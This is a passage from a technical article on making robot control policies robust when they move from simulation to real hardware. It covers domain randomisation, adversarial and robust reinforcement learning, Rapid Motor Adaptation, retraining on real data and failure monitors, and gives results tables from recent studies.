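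*Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison of three ways to train two VLAs, tested on a real Franka arm. The first method trained the models to imitate 20 to 50 human demonstrations of each task on the real robot. The second added 1,000 simulated demonstrations. The third, called RL-Co, started with the second method and then added reinforcement learning in simulation. During the reinforcement learning, the models kept training on the real demonstrations so that they would not lose what they had learned from them.

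The team tested one trained model for each combination of VLA, task and method, with these numbers of successes:

| Model and task | Trials per method | Real demonstrations only | Real and simulated demonstrations | RL-Co |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, pick and place | 64 | 4 | 15 | 37 |
| OpenVLA, push a cube | 60 | 12 | 31 | 41 |
| OpenVLA, open a drawer | 20 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| OpenVLA, close a drawer | 20 | 2 | 17 | 19 |
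| $\pi_{0.5}$, pick and place | 64 | 46 | 44 | 52 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, push a cube | 60 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, open a drawer | 20 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, close a drawer | 20 | 7 | 19 | 20 |

RL-Co did best in every row. Some differences are small enough to be due to chance, such as 52 successes versus 44 in 64 trials. A difference of 13 versus 2 in 20 trials is hard to explain by chance, but training the same model again could still give a different result.

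Shi and colleagues tested how well the advantage held up under changed conditions by giving the $\pi_{0.5}$ models unfamiliar objects to pick up and, in a separate test, starting the arm from unfamiliar positions, with its gripper shifted by 5 centimetres and turned by 30 degrees. The model trained only on real demonstrations performed much worse under both changes. Adding simulated demonstrations reduced the drop in performance, and RL-Co had the smallest drop of the three. This fits the idea that a policy benefits from practising recovery from its own mistakes, but the evidence covers only one task and one model. RL-Co also had more simulated practice than the other methods, which may explain part of its lead.

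In the same experiments, reinforcement learning did badly without real data. When the team removed the real demonstrations from both stages, the model succeeded in only 6.3 per cent of real pick-and-place attempts, compared with 71.9 per cent for the model that had copied real demonstrations and used no simulation. A model trained in simulation with many different table and background textures reached 10.9 per cent. Success also fell substantially when the team removed the real demonstrations from the reinforcement learning stage alone.

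Training on real data does not guarantee an improvement either. After further reinforcement learning on the Teflon ramp, the Go2's copied policy could not cross at all. In these experiments, a policy's robustness depended more on its training conditions than on whether it learned from rewards or demonstrations.

### What simulated benchmarks leave out

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* never changes mass, friction, stiffness or damping. When the robot drops an object, the simulator places it within reach without modelling the fall. The benchmark therefore cannot show how a policy would handle a slippery cup or a heavier box. Chen and colleagues do vary friction and mass, but they can only test effects that their simulators include. For example, a simulator that treats all ground as rigid could not have revealed the Go2's trouble with memory foam.

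The benchmarks also do not include how often each change occurs in practice. No robot on Earth will experience a 40 per cent change in gravity, though it is a convenient way to stress a controller. For the battery task, by contrast, Chen and colleagues checked their settings against logs from the real robot. The robot's delay of 83 milliseconds matched the second of their four levels, so the two highest levels were harsher than normal operation. Without such information, an average over a list of shifts depends heavily on which shifts the designers chose.

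Even a realistic list is useful only if success in simulation predicts success in the real world. In the navigation tests by Kadian and colleagues, how well simulation predicted real success depended heavily on a single collision setting.

Physical tests avoid these problems, but they usually include few trials. The drawer policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 85 per cent. Measuring rare failures takes far more trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, engineers would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure.

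O'Shei (2026), in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, argues that the cost of physical testing pushes researchers to rely on simulation or to report only their successful lab runs. He describes RoboColosseum, a planned project that would provide more than 100 robots in 140 environments for 10,000 hours of testing. Its organizers intend to publish every run, including failures.

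## Training against a range of conditions

The most direct way to prepare a policy for changed conditions is to change the conditions during training. Engineers can choose the changes at random, train a second program to find harmful ones, or calculate the worst outcome within a defined set of conditions.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains one policy in many simulated versions of the world:

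1. Choose which parameters to vary, such as friction, mass and delay, and set a range for each.
2. At the start of an episode, draw a value for each parameter and keep it until the episode ends.
3. Run the current policy in that version of the world and record the rewards.
4. After many episodes, adjust the policy's weights to raise the average return across all the versions.
5. Repeat with new draws.

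If $\xi$ stands for one set of drawn values and $p(\xi)$ for the distribution the engineer chose, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big]$$

The policy does not see $\xi$, although one with memory may infer part of it from how the robot moves.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, used this method as a baseline for TOCABI, a 1.8-metre humanoid weighing about 100 kilograms. They varied floor friction and the mass of each body part between 60 and 140 per cent of normal, delayed commands by up to 10 milliseconds, and gave the robot random pushes.

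The same idea works for images. *VLK* (2026) tested a camera-guided humanoid in simulation while the lighting and the camera varied. The robot walked successfully in 41 per cent of attempts after training with no visual variation, 48 per cent with varied cameras, 87 per cent with varied lighting, and 90 per cent with both. The tests used the same two kinds of variation as the training, so they do not show how the policy would perform under other changes, such as a dirty lens.

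### Adversarial training

Random draws seldom produce the most damaging disturbance at the most damaging moment. In adversarial training, a second learner, called the adversary, searches for such disturbances. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) set this up as a zero-sum game, in which the policy $\pi$ tries to maximise the return and the adversary $\nu$ tries to minimise it:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t, d_t)\right], \qquad \|d_t\| \le d_{\max}$$

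Here $d_t$ is the adversary's disturbance at step $t$, and $d_{\max}$ is its largest permitted size. The two learners take turns training, each against a fixed version of the other. In the version that Chen and colleagues tested on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, the adversary could push on the foot with up to 5 newtons.

The limit matters because the adversary tends to use all of it. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the strongest disturbance is almost always the adversary's best choice in a zero-sum game. A policy that can barely stand then faces maximum pushes from the start. To address this, the paper gave the adversary some reward for cooperating, so that it began with weak disturbances and strengthened them as the policy improved.

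The adversary can also learn faster than the policy. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) lists this as a cause of overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. Later methods restrict the adversary, but they often need extra tuning or limit the kinds of disturbance it can produce.

### The robust Markov decision process

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition rule $P$ with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible rules. The best policy is the one with the highest return under the worst rule in the set:

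$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; J(\pi, P)$$

When the sets of states and actions are small enough to list, a program can calculate this policy by repeating a robust Bellman update. Let $Q_k(s,a)$ be the current estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. As Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) explain in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, each round replaces every estimate with

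$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$$

The set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ contains every next-state distribution considered possible after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The robust Bellman update uses whichever of these distributions gives the lowest value, whereas an ordinary update uses one fixed distribution.

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 60 with probability 0.1. The average value is 96. If the true probabilities may differ by up to 5 percentage points, the worst case is probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, which lower the average to 94.

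Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds are enough to cut it to a hundredth. Chi and colleagues also report that when the set limits total variation distance, as in this example, learning a robust policy takes no more simulated samples than learning an ordinary one, and sometimes fewer. A walking robot has far too many states for such a table, so in robotics the exact method is mainly useful for understanding what neural-network methods approximate.

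### The ledge with an uncertain slip rate

The robot on the loading dock had a choice between a 10-step route along an edge and a 14-step detour. It lost 1 point per step and 100 for a fall, so the detour always scored −14. Suppose the engineers do not know the slip rate and train on a range that starts at zero:

| Slip rates in training | Ledge, average | Ledge, worst case | Average-case choice | Worst-case choice |
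|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3% | −11.5 | −13.0 | Ledge | Ledge |
| 0 to 0.5% | −12.5 | −14.9 | Ledge | Detour |
| 0 to 1% | −14.9 | −19.6 | Detour | Detour |

The averages assume that every slip rate in the range is equally likely. With rates up to 0.5 per cent, a policy trained with domain randomisation takes the ledge because falls lose it 2.5 points on average, less than the 4 points the route saves. Worst-case training considers only the 0.5 per cent slip rate, so its policy takes the detour.

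The robust Bellman update computes the worst-case figure by working backwards from the end of the ledge. The expected penalty for falling is 0.5 points with one step left, just under 1 point with two, and 4.9 points with ten. The ten steps themselves subtract another 10 points, so the total is −14.9.

If the real slip rate is 5 per cent, every policy that learned to take the ledge will fall on 40 per cent of crossings, including the worst-case policy trained on rates up to 0.3 per cent. The range of slip rates used in training therefore matters at least as much as the choice between average-case and worst-case training. Average-case training also depends on how often each condition appears. If one training floor in ten had a 5 per cent slip rate and the others had none, the two routes would score almost the same.

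A wide range also has a cost. If the real floor is never slippery, the detour wastes 4 points on every crossing.

### Why the worst case has to be separable

The robust Bellman update finds the worst-case probabilities separately for each state and action. This is valid only if the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others, a condition called rectangularity. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) contrasts this condition with an uncertainty set that has a fixed limit on total error across the whole model, so a large error in one place leaves less room for error elsewhere.

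Suppose the engineers know that the ledge is dry except for at most one puddle, but not where the puddle is. The robot has a 3 per cent chance of slipping and falling if it steps in the puddle, so the ledge's worst-case score is −13, which beats the detour. A rectangular set cannot express "at most one puddle" because it lets each of the ten steps be wet independently. In its worst case all ten are wet, which raises the chance of a fall to 26 per cent and lowers the score to −36.3. The robot therefore takes the detour, even though the engineers know that the ledge does not have ten puddles.

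Dropping the assumption makes the calculation much harder. With no restriction on the set, even approximating a single policy's worst-case return is NP-hard (*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, 2026), so no known method is fast on all large problems. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that without rectangularity, no update of this kind reliably shrinks the error each round.

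One compromise keeps states independent but links the errors for different actions in the same state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) also covers a family of sets called "lightning does not strike twice", which limits how many places can deviate from the expected model, as in the puddle example.

### From early demonstrations to standard practice

Domain randomisation first became well known through work in computer vision. In 2017, researchers trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, as *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) recounts.

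OpenAI applied the method to a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom. In 2018 it reported that a policy trained in randomised simulation could turn a block to a median of 13 target positions in a row on the real hand, compared with a median of zero for a policy trained without randomisation. The company's next system widened the randomisation ranges automatically as the policy improved, and in 2019 it solved a Rubik's Cube with one hand. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy controlled the hand. The system succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts on moderately scrambled cubes and 20 per cent on the hardest ones.

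Other landmark projects relied heavily on more accurate simulators. In 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich trained the four-legged ANYmal to walk at 1.5 metres a second, about 25 per cent faster than its previous record. They replaced the simulator's motor model with a neural network fitted to recordings from the real motors. In 2023, the University of Zurich reported that its racing drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its developers also used real flights to correct the simulator's errors in sensing and movement. They warned that Swift could fail if its surroundings looked different from those in training, for instance under different lighting.

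Randomisation is now routine for legged robots, and *FADA* (2026) calls it standard for humanoid walking and whole-body control. Training has also become much faster. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes humanoids learning to walk on rough ground in 15 minutes, with delayed commands, varied mass and friction, and, in the hardest setting, a push every one to three seconds. PPO, the standard algorithm, struggled with the frequent pushes while two newer algorithms coped, so the range of conditions a policy can handle depends partly on the algorithm used to train it.

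Robots of the same model also differ from one another. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training one network on thousands of simulated humanoids with different physical properties, then running it unchanged on ten real ones. The company gives no failure rates and acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots.

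Engineers still choose many of the ranges after watching a robot fail. In *HuMBLE* (2026), humanoid behaviours that looked fine in simulation often made the real robot stumble, because its stiff ankles could not adjust when a foot landed at an unexpected angle, so the team added random bumps to the simulated ground. For the Atlas R1 humanoid, they also varied joint friction because its ankle mechanism tended to stick.

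### When the range is too wide

*FADA* notes that broad randomisation often makes a policy overly conservative instead of well suited to the robot it will run on. A policy that must walk on ice, carry heavy loads and cope with weak motors may shuffle everywhere, even when the floor is dry and the battery is full.

Gradual training can reduce this drawback. *HuMBLE* kept the ground flat for the first half of training so the policy could learn a natural walking style before it met bumps. OpenAI's automatic widening of the ranges worked on a similar principle. Neither approach removes the basic conflict, because a robust policy that cannot tell ice from concrete must use much the same gait on both.

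### Effects the simulator leaves out

Randomising a simulator's parameters can produce only the effects that its equations allow. Cha and colleagues show that changing a simulated robot's mass, friction or damping has the same effect as adding certain torques at its joints. But if the simulator has no equation for a springy joint, no choice of mass or friction will reproduce a spring's torques.

They therefore generated the extra torques directly. At the start of each episode, they gave a small neural network random weights and used it to turn the robot's current state into disturbances of up to 50 newton-metres at each joint, so the simulated physics differed from one episode to the next. Half of the simulated robots trained without these disturbances so that the policy could still learn a proper gait.

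The team then told simulated robots to walk at 0.8 metres a second in three conditions, including one with springs in the joints that none of the policies had met in training. A third group of policies had trained with simpler random forces that did not depend on the robot's state:

| Training method | Normal motors | Joint damping and friction at the top of the training range | Springy joints |
|---|---|---|---|
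| Domain randomisation | 0.42 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
| Simple random forces | 0.72 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| State-dependent torques | 0.83 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The domain-randomised policies were already slow with normal motors, so a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap. Even the best method lost more than half its speed with springy joints.

Tests on the real TOCABI showed a similar pattern. Policies from all three methods walked about equally well on the laboratory's uneven, slippery floor. On a gym mat 6 centimetres thick, every domain-randomised policy fell, some of those trained with simple forces crossed it, and all of those trained with state-dependent torques did. Disturbing the joints this way can imitate many unmodelled physical effects, but not a misplaced camera or a faulty sensor.

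Training a policy on one kind of change sometimes helps it handle another. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Hopper, a domain-randomised policy performed best under delays, although its training had varied only gravity, body dimensions and motor strength. The Go2 also sometimes crossed memory foam without having trained on soft ground. Engineers can't count on this carry-over without testing for it.

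### What the benchmarks found about robust training

In Chen and colleagues' main comparison, robust algorithms' lead over standard ones halved as the changes grew more severe. Comparing each robust algorithm with the standard one it builds on better shows the effect of robust training. By that measure, methods that disturbed the simulated environment, through domain randomisation or an adversary, gained 6.6 points. Robust methods that learned from fixed recordings mostly gained less, perhaps because the recordings contained few of the tested changes.

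The training ranges may explain some of the shrinking lead. For the simulated legged robots, domain randomisation varied gravity, body dimensions and motor strength by up to 10 per cent, while the tests varied them by up to 40 per cent. Only the mildest tests fell within the training range. The benchmark did not include wider training ranges, and many of its robust algorithms do not use such ranges at all, so this can be only part of the explanation.

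Training against a range of conditions also cannot make up for something missing from the objective. The drawer-opening policy that overstrained the arm in every episode had trained with domain randomisation. A second policy, trained with a method called SPiDR, opened the drawer just as often but kept within the limit on joint strain in 84 per cent of episodes. SPiDR also uses randomised simulations, but it includes the strain limit in training and adds a penalty where the simulations give different predictions of what will happen next.

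*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested whether practice with changed conditions carries over to new tasks. The team gave $\pi_{0.5}$ extra training on eight tasks with ten demonstrations each, covering five kinds of change. They then tested it on different tasks with the same kinds of change. This was imitation, not reinforcement learning, but the question about ranges is the same:

| What changed | Success before | Success after |
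|---|---|---|
| Position of the object | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Position of the container or surface | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Camera position or calibration | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Robot's starting state | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% |

Obstacles account for more than two-thirds of the improvement; excluding them, the average rose only from 54.9 to 63.6 per cent. A way of moving around one obstacle can work for many objects, but a shifted camera changes how every image relates to the robot's movements. Cosmos Policy, another tested model, succeeded in 57.1 per cent of attempts under the camera changes without this extra training, so its original design or training data helped it more than the added demonstrations helped $\pi_{0.5}$.

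### Whether more simulation will be enough

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects scale to solve most of these problems. He argues that robotics will follow language models, with large networks first learning from demonstrations and then improving through reinforcement learning in simulation. He thinks that demonstrations alone leave robots unreliable and that people cannot keep correcting them by hand for every new task. He has "a high degree of confidence" in bringing real situations into conventional simulators, training the policy there, and returning it to the real world.

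The results so far give this view some support. Humanoid walking now takes minutes to train under conditions that would be hard to practise on a real robot. In the RL-Co experiments, reinforcement learning in simulation helped a real robot arm, but only alongside real demonstrations.

*learned sims*, an essay on robot simulators, agrees that the best robotics companies will have the best simulators but predicts that hand-built ones will "hit a wall" because engineers would have to model more and more objects, materials and events as robots enter more varied places. It proposes learning simulators from data instead, but Singh found with ANYmal that policies can exploit errors in a learned simulator too.

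Simulation has worked best for walking, but Nikita Rudin, who runs Flexion Robotics, considers even that problem far from solved. In TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026), he says that adding camera images makes the move from simulation to reality much harder.

The disagreement is partly about what "more simulation" means. Running more episodes can help a policy that has seen too few combinations of friction, mass and delay within the existing ranges, but it doesn't add anything the simulator lacks, such as the Go2's memory foam. Vedder's proposal depends on a person or program recognising which failures the simulator cannot yet reproduce, and on continuing to update the simulator with information about those gaps from real robots.

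## Adapting during and after deployment

A robot can infer the conditions from its own movements as it walks and adjust its gait to suit them, instead of using one cautious gait everywhere. Where that fails, engineers can collect data on the real robot and retrain the policy.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

A simulator contains the exact friction and payload in every episode, while a real robot usually can't measure them. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used this difference to train a controller for the A1, a four-legged Unitree robot that weighs about 12 kilograms. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, works as follows:

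1. Train a base policy in simulation with reinforcement learning. Besides the robot's state and last action, give it 17 physical values from the simulator, including the payload, the friction and the strength of each motor. An encoder network compresses these into eight numbers, and it trains together with the policy, so the eight numbers come to hold whatever helps in choosing actions.
2. Train another network, the adaptation module, to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of states and actions. The simulator supplies the right answers.
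3. During this training, let the simulated robot walk on the module's own estimates. These are poor at first, so the data include plenty of stumbles. DAgger uses the same idea.
4. On the real robot, run both networks with their weights fixed. The base policy acts 100 times a second, and the module updates its estimate 10 times a second.

The module can work because the same command moves a heavy robot differently from a light one. It doesn't have to recover the physical values. A robot whose motors are 10 per cent weaker accelerates much like one that is 11 per cent heavier, so its motion may not show which is the case, but the policy needs a similar correction in both cases. In simulated tests, the full method succeeded in 73.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 56.5 per cent for a version that estimated the 17 values directly, 62.4 per cent for a domain-randomised policy, and 76.2 per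 cent for a policy that received the true values.

The team then compared three controllers on the real A1, usually with five trials each: the full method, the same policy without the module, and the manufacturer's own controller. With the full method, the robot crossed uneven foam every time, while the manufacturer's controller failed. The full method also let the robot carry 12 kilograms, its own weight, with a high success rate. Without the module, the robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kilograms, but it stopped moving forward. With the module, and plastic over its feet, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 per cent of runs.

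The Go2 that failed on Teflon also had half a second of history, but its training covered friction only down to 0.2, while the A1's went down to 0.05. This may partly explain the different results, although the robots and surfaces also differed.

### Newer versions

Other researchers have applied the idea to two-legged robots, robot arms, and hands that rotate objects, according to *DexFormer* (2026). *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025) also trains a humanoid's network to predict how the robot will move next, so that the network extracts more information from the robot's history.

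Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, turned the method towards changes in the robot's own body. Their module estimates joint limits and payload from 0.4 seconds of movement. They tested a real Go2 ten times in each condition:

| Change to the robot | Successes without adaptation | Successes with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Front right leg limited to 10% of its range | 0 | 3 |
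| Front right leg limited to 30% of its range | 2 | 8 |
| 2.5 kg payload | 3 | 7 |
| 5 kg payload | 0 | 5 |

Adaptation helped in every condition, yet the robot still failed half its trials with the heavier payload.

Policies need longer to adapt to some changes. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained a policy on some 100,000 randomly generated robots and gave it up to about 18 seconds of memory, which it keeps after a fall. When the researchers locked one knee of a Go2 robot, it tipped forwards, then began walking on three legs within two to three seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it needed seven or eight seconds to find a gait that worked. These were single demonstrations, so they give no success rate. In simulation, the policy scored 0.96 out of 1 on ten robots it had never controlled, compared with 0.99 for policies trained on each robot separately. Training it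 took about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for one robot.

### What recent movement can and cannot reveal

A network can infer a condition from a robot's motion only if the condition affects that motion. A robot taking short, flat steps moves in almost the same way whether the friction is 0.4 or 0.8, so the network can't detect a slippery floor until a foot slides. Kumar and colleagues therefore wanted to add a camera, which can show a hazard before the robot touches it.

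Inference also takes time. The lean of a toppling one-metre stick grows about 3.5-fold in 0.4 seconds, while the policy still acts on its old estimate. The A1 sometimes failed after a sudden drop on stairs. In another *LocoFormer* demonstration, a robot walking on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first trial and walked steadily on its third. Remembering a mistake helps only if the robot survives it, and a robot that steps off a loading dock may not.

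If an effect was absent from training, the module can only respond as it would to the simulated conditions that produce the most similar movement. This can work well enough, as when the A1 crossed a foam mattress after training only on rigid ground. But the response can also be wrong, and the module's output doesn't indicate when no training condition fits.

Estimates can also be badly wrong for conditions that the simulator does include. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, tested five methods on a simulated TRON 1, a two-legged robot of about 19 kilograms with points for feet:

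| Method | Success with a 15 kg load | Success at a friction of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation over a narrow range | 3% | 54% |
| Randomisation over a wide range | 0% | 0% |
| Fitting mass and friction to recorded motion, then training | 96% | 0% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation, wide range | 70% | 95% |
| Retraining in a model adjusted with new data | 97% | 99% |

The wide range covered both conditions, but the randomised policy learned to walk on its knees, which the team counted as a failure. Rapid Motor Adaptation did far better with the same range, so in this case inferring the conditions recovered much of the performance lost to excessive caution. The fitting method estimated the friction as 0.89 instead of 0.25, and the policy trained on that estimate failed completely.

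### Retraining on data from the robot

The last method in the table changes the policy's weights. Dai and colleagues ran 20 different policies on the robot for about half an hour in each condition, used the recordings to adjust a neural-network model of the robot's movement, and continued training the policy inside that model. On the real robot, the original policy failed all five trials with the load and all five on an oiled sheet. The retrained policies succeeded in four of the five trials with the load and all five on the sheet. The team did not run Rapid Motor Adaptation on the real robot.

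The adjusted model was reliable only for short predictions. The team normally trained the policy on simulated runs of two seconds. When they extended the runs to 20 seconds, the policy's success rate under low friction in a simulated test dropped from 94 to 13 per cent, because the model's errors accumulated.

Companies such as Boston Dynamics, with its Spot robot, use a longer version of this cycle that includes tests before each release. Physical Intelligence's VLA $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (2025) learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections from people. A separate network, the value function, estimates how well a task is going. During training, each action is labeled by whether it turned out better than the value function predicted, and the VLA receives this label as an extra input. Engineers can then set the label to request better actions. Failed attempts are still useful training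 data because the VLA learns them as examples of worse actions.

A long task often fails at one difficult step. If three steps succeed 95, 50 and 95 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. Raising the weak step to 95 per cent brings the total to 86 per cent. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PARTS, a method that freezes the vision-language-action model (VLA) and trains a small network for each weak step. The network makes limited corrections to the VLA's movements and earns a reward whenever the step succeeds. Each attempt at a step lasts 3 to 15 seconds, so the robot gets far more practice at it per hour than it would by repeating the whole task.

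For one test, a Franka arm had to unplug a cable from one router and plug it into another. Each training method started from the same VLA and had 29 minutes of robot time, not counting resets:

| What the training changed | Successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original VLA) | 10 |
| The random noise fed into the VLA | 13 |
| A small network that takes over for the rest of the task | 14 |
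| The VLA's own weights, plus a network that edits its actions | 4 |
| A small network for the weak step only (PARTS) | 19 |

The middle rows could differ from the original VLA by chance, but 19 successes against 10 is a clear gain. After 17 minutes of practice, PARTS also raised the share of Lego bricks that a two-armed robot sorted in time from 54 to 82 per cent, by correcting only how far the grippers closed. It quadrupled the success rate on a harder task, putting earbuds into their case.

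Company reports describe longer runs. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* (June 2026) gives these results for its two-armed robot, which began with policies trained on demonstrations and then practised on the real hardware. All the figures are the company's own:

| Task | Robot time | Success before | Success after | Change in hourly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking metal rings from a bin | 5 days | 60% of grasps | 67% of grasps | +42% |
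| Handing bottles to a person | 3 days | 80% | 98% | +85% |
| Lifting storage totes | 4 days | 77.6% | 98.9% | +129% |

Humanoid's target is 99.9 per cent, so the failure rate for totes would have to drop elevenfold again. The company expects more robot time to be enough, because progress on the real robot has so far followed a simulated run that went on to reach 100 per cent. This early match is limited evidence, because the remaining failures are likely to be rare ones whose causes the simulation may not include.

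Humanoid's method of measuring progress is more convincing. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the robot was still using the original policy in about a tenth of its episodes, and that policy's reward rose just as much. The gain therefore came from a change in conditions rather than from training. Humanoid says it now measures every gain against the old policy running over the same period. Learning at customers' sites, where each supervisor's intervention would count as a failure, is still only planned.

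### Detecting a failure before it happens

Both retraining and human help depend on noticing that something has gone wrong. A monitor calculates a score while the robot works and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The score can measure unfamiliarity, based on how much several networks' predictions of what will happen next differ. Dai and colleagues, like Singh, used such a score as a penalty during training.

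Agia developed two monitors that need no examples of failure. Many policies plan a short series of actions, carry out the first few and plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. The first monitor checks whether the plans agree where they overlap, because repeated contradictions probably mean the robot is behaving erratically. A robot can also consistently repeat the same useless movement, so the second monitor uses a model that interprets images and text to check whether the task is making progress.

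Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, instead trained a small network on successful and failed runs. It reads the VLA's internal activity and outputs a risk score $r_t$ at each step. The alarm sounds when

$$r_t > \mu_t + q_\alpha$$

Here $\mu_t$ is a typical score at that point in a successful run, and $q_\alpha$ is a safety margin. Engineers choose $\alpha$, roughly the share of successful runs in which they will accept a false alarm, and calculate the margin from a separate set of successful runs. A smaller $\alpha$ widens the margin, which reduces false alarms but misses more failures.

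This calculation holds only if the robot's working conditions resemble those in the recorded runs. New lighting might raise the score in a run that is going well, or a new kind of failure might leave it low. The same distribution shift that affects a policy can therefore affect its monitor. Rajaprakash and colleagues added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions, both when training the network and when setting the threshold.

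The results are F1 scores, averaged over nine values of $\alpha$. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. On a real robot running the VLA $\pi_0$, the added runs raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, but sounding the alarm in every run would have scored 0.73. With a related model, $\pi_0$-FAST, on the same setup, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for constant alarms. Constant alarms score well because more than half of these test runs failed and F1 doesn't count successful runs that correctly trigger no alarm, but they would be useless in a factory.

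False alarms become a bigger problem as robots improve. Suppose a robot fails in 1 per cent of its runs, and a monitor catches 80 per cent of those failures but also interrupts 10 per cent of the good runs. In 1,000 runs, the monitor will catch 8 failures, miss 2 and raise 99 false alarms. Staff who find that more than nine alarms in ten are false may start to ignore them. The robot also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a two-legged robot can't safely stop in mid-stride.

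### Is this hand-coding by other means?

When engineers wait for a failure, collect data about it and retrain, some of their work resembles a programmer adding exceptions one at a time. Dai and colleagues collected separate data for the load and for the oil. Su and colleagues had people identify each weak step and write down when it starts, which movements the network may correct and what counts as success. For the Lego task, success meant lifting a brick at least 5 centimetres and holding it for a second. AI coding models turned these descriptions into programs, which ran unchanged while the robot practised.

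Unlike a hand-coded fix, training can improve performance in cases it didn't include. Humanoid's robot practised handing over only water bottles, but the company reports that its hourly output also rose by 40 per cent with snack cans and by 13 per cent with small soft bags. Nobody had to write a rule for gripping a can. The smaller gain for bags suggests a limit, since gripping a soft bag well takes a technique that the robot can't learn from bottles. Rapid Motor Adaptation goes further, because one trained module covers every combination of load, friction and motor strength in its range, including those that never came up in training.

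A failure still has to happen before anyone can learn from it, but large fleets encounter rare failures sooner. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs would appear about every ten days on a robot that makes 1,000 runs a day, and about ten times a day across 100 such robots. One update could then fix it for all of them. Learning from failures in this way is reasonable for dropped bottles, but not for a failure that injures someone the first time it happens.

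Retraining can also damage existing skills. In the cable test, the method that changed the VLA's own weights cut successes from 10 to 4, and the robot sometimes failed at unplugging, which it had previously done reliably. Su and colleagues ran that method without the human corrections it normally uses, so it may do better with them. Humanoid found that the idle arm slowly drifted out of position during long training runs because nothing in the reward kept it still. An extra training term fixed this. The company otherwise reports little forgetting. Its robot still obeyed instructions about which arm to use, although it hadn't practised them.

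Freezing the VLA and training small additions, as PARTS does, protects the old skills as long as the additions switch on only at the right moments. Otherwise, engineers have to test the old skills again after each update. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to confirm with 95 per cent confidence that one skill still works at least 99 per cent of the time, so a robot with 50 skills would need about 15,000 runs per update. Hand-written controllers have the same problem, as with the scoring function in Spot's earlier controller. But a programmer can often see which parts of a program use a changed line, whereas a change to a network's weights may affect any of its behaviour.

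## Whether every edge case can be listed in code

An engineer who retrains a policy after a failure has to collect examples of what went wrong. An engineer who hand-codes a fix has to describe the situation and state what the robot should do about it. Roboticists who think this impractical outside narrow settings usually give one or more of these reasons:

1. Ordinary conditions combine in too many ways.
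2. Many situations are so rare that nobody thinks of them in advance.
3. Every rule has exceptions, and nobody can finish listing them.
4. A rule is useless unless the robot can tell when it applies.
5. For many physical skills, nobody can write down the correct response.

### Combinations of conditions

Suppose an engineer lists 20 conditions that are each either present or absent, such as a wet floor, a low battery or a person nearby. These conditions can combine in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, ways. Testing every combination at one minute each would take about two years, and adding ten more conditions would increase that to about two thousand years.

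Software testers face the same problem, and *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a way round it called a covering array. This is a table of tests that includes every combination of values for any two conditions, or any three, or however many the tester chooses. Each test sets all 20 conditions at once, so it checks one combination of values for each of the 190 pairs of conditions.

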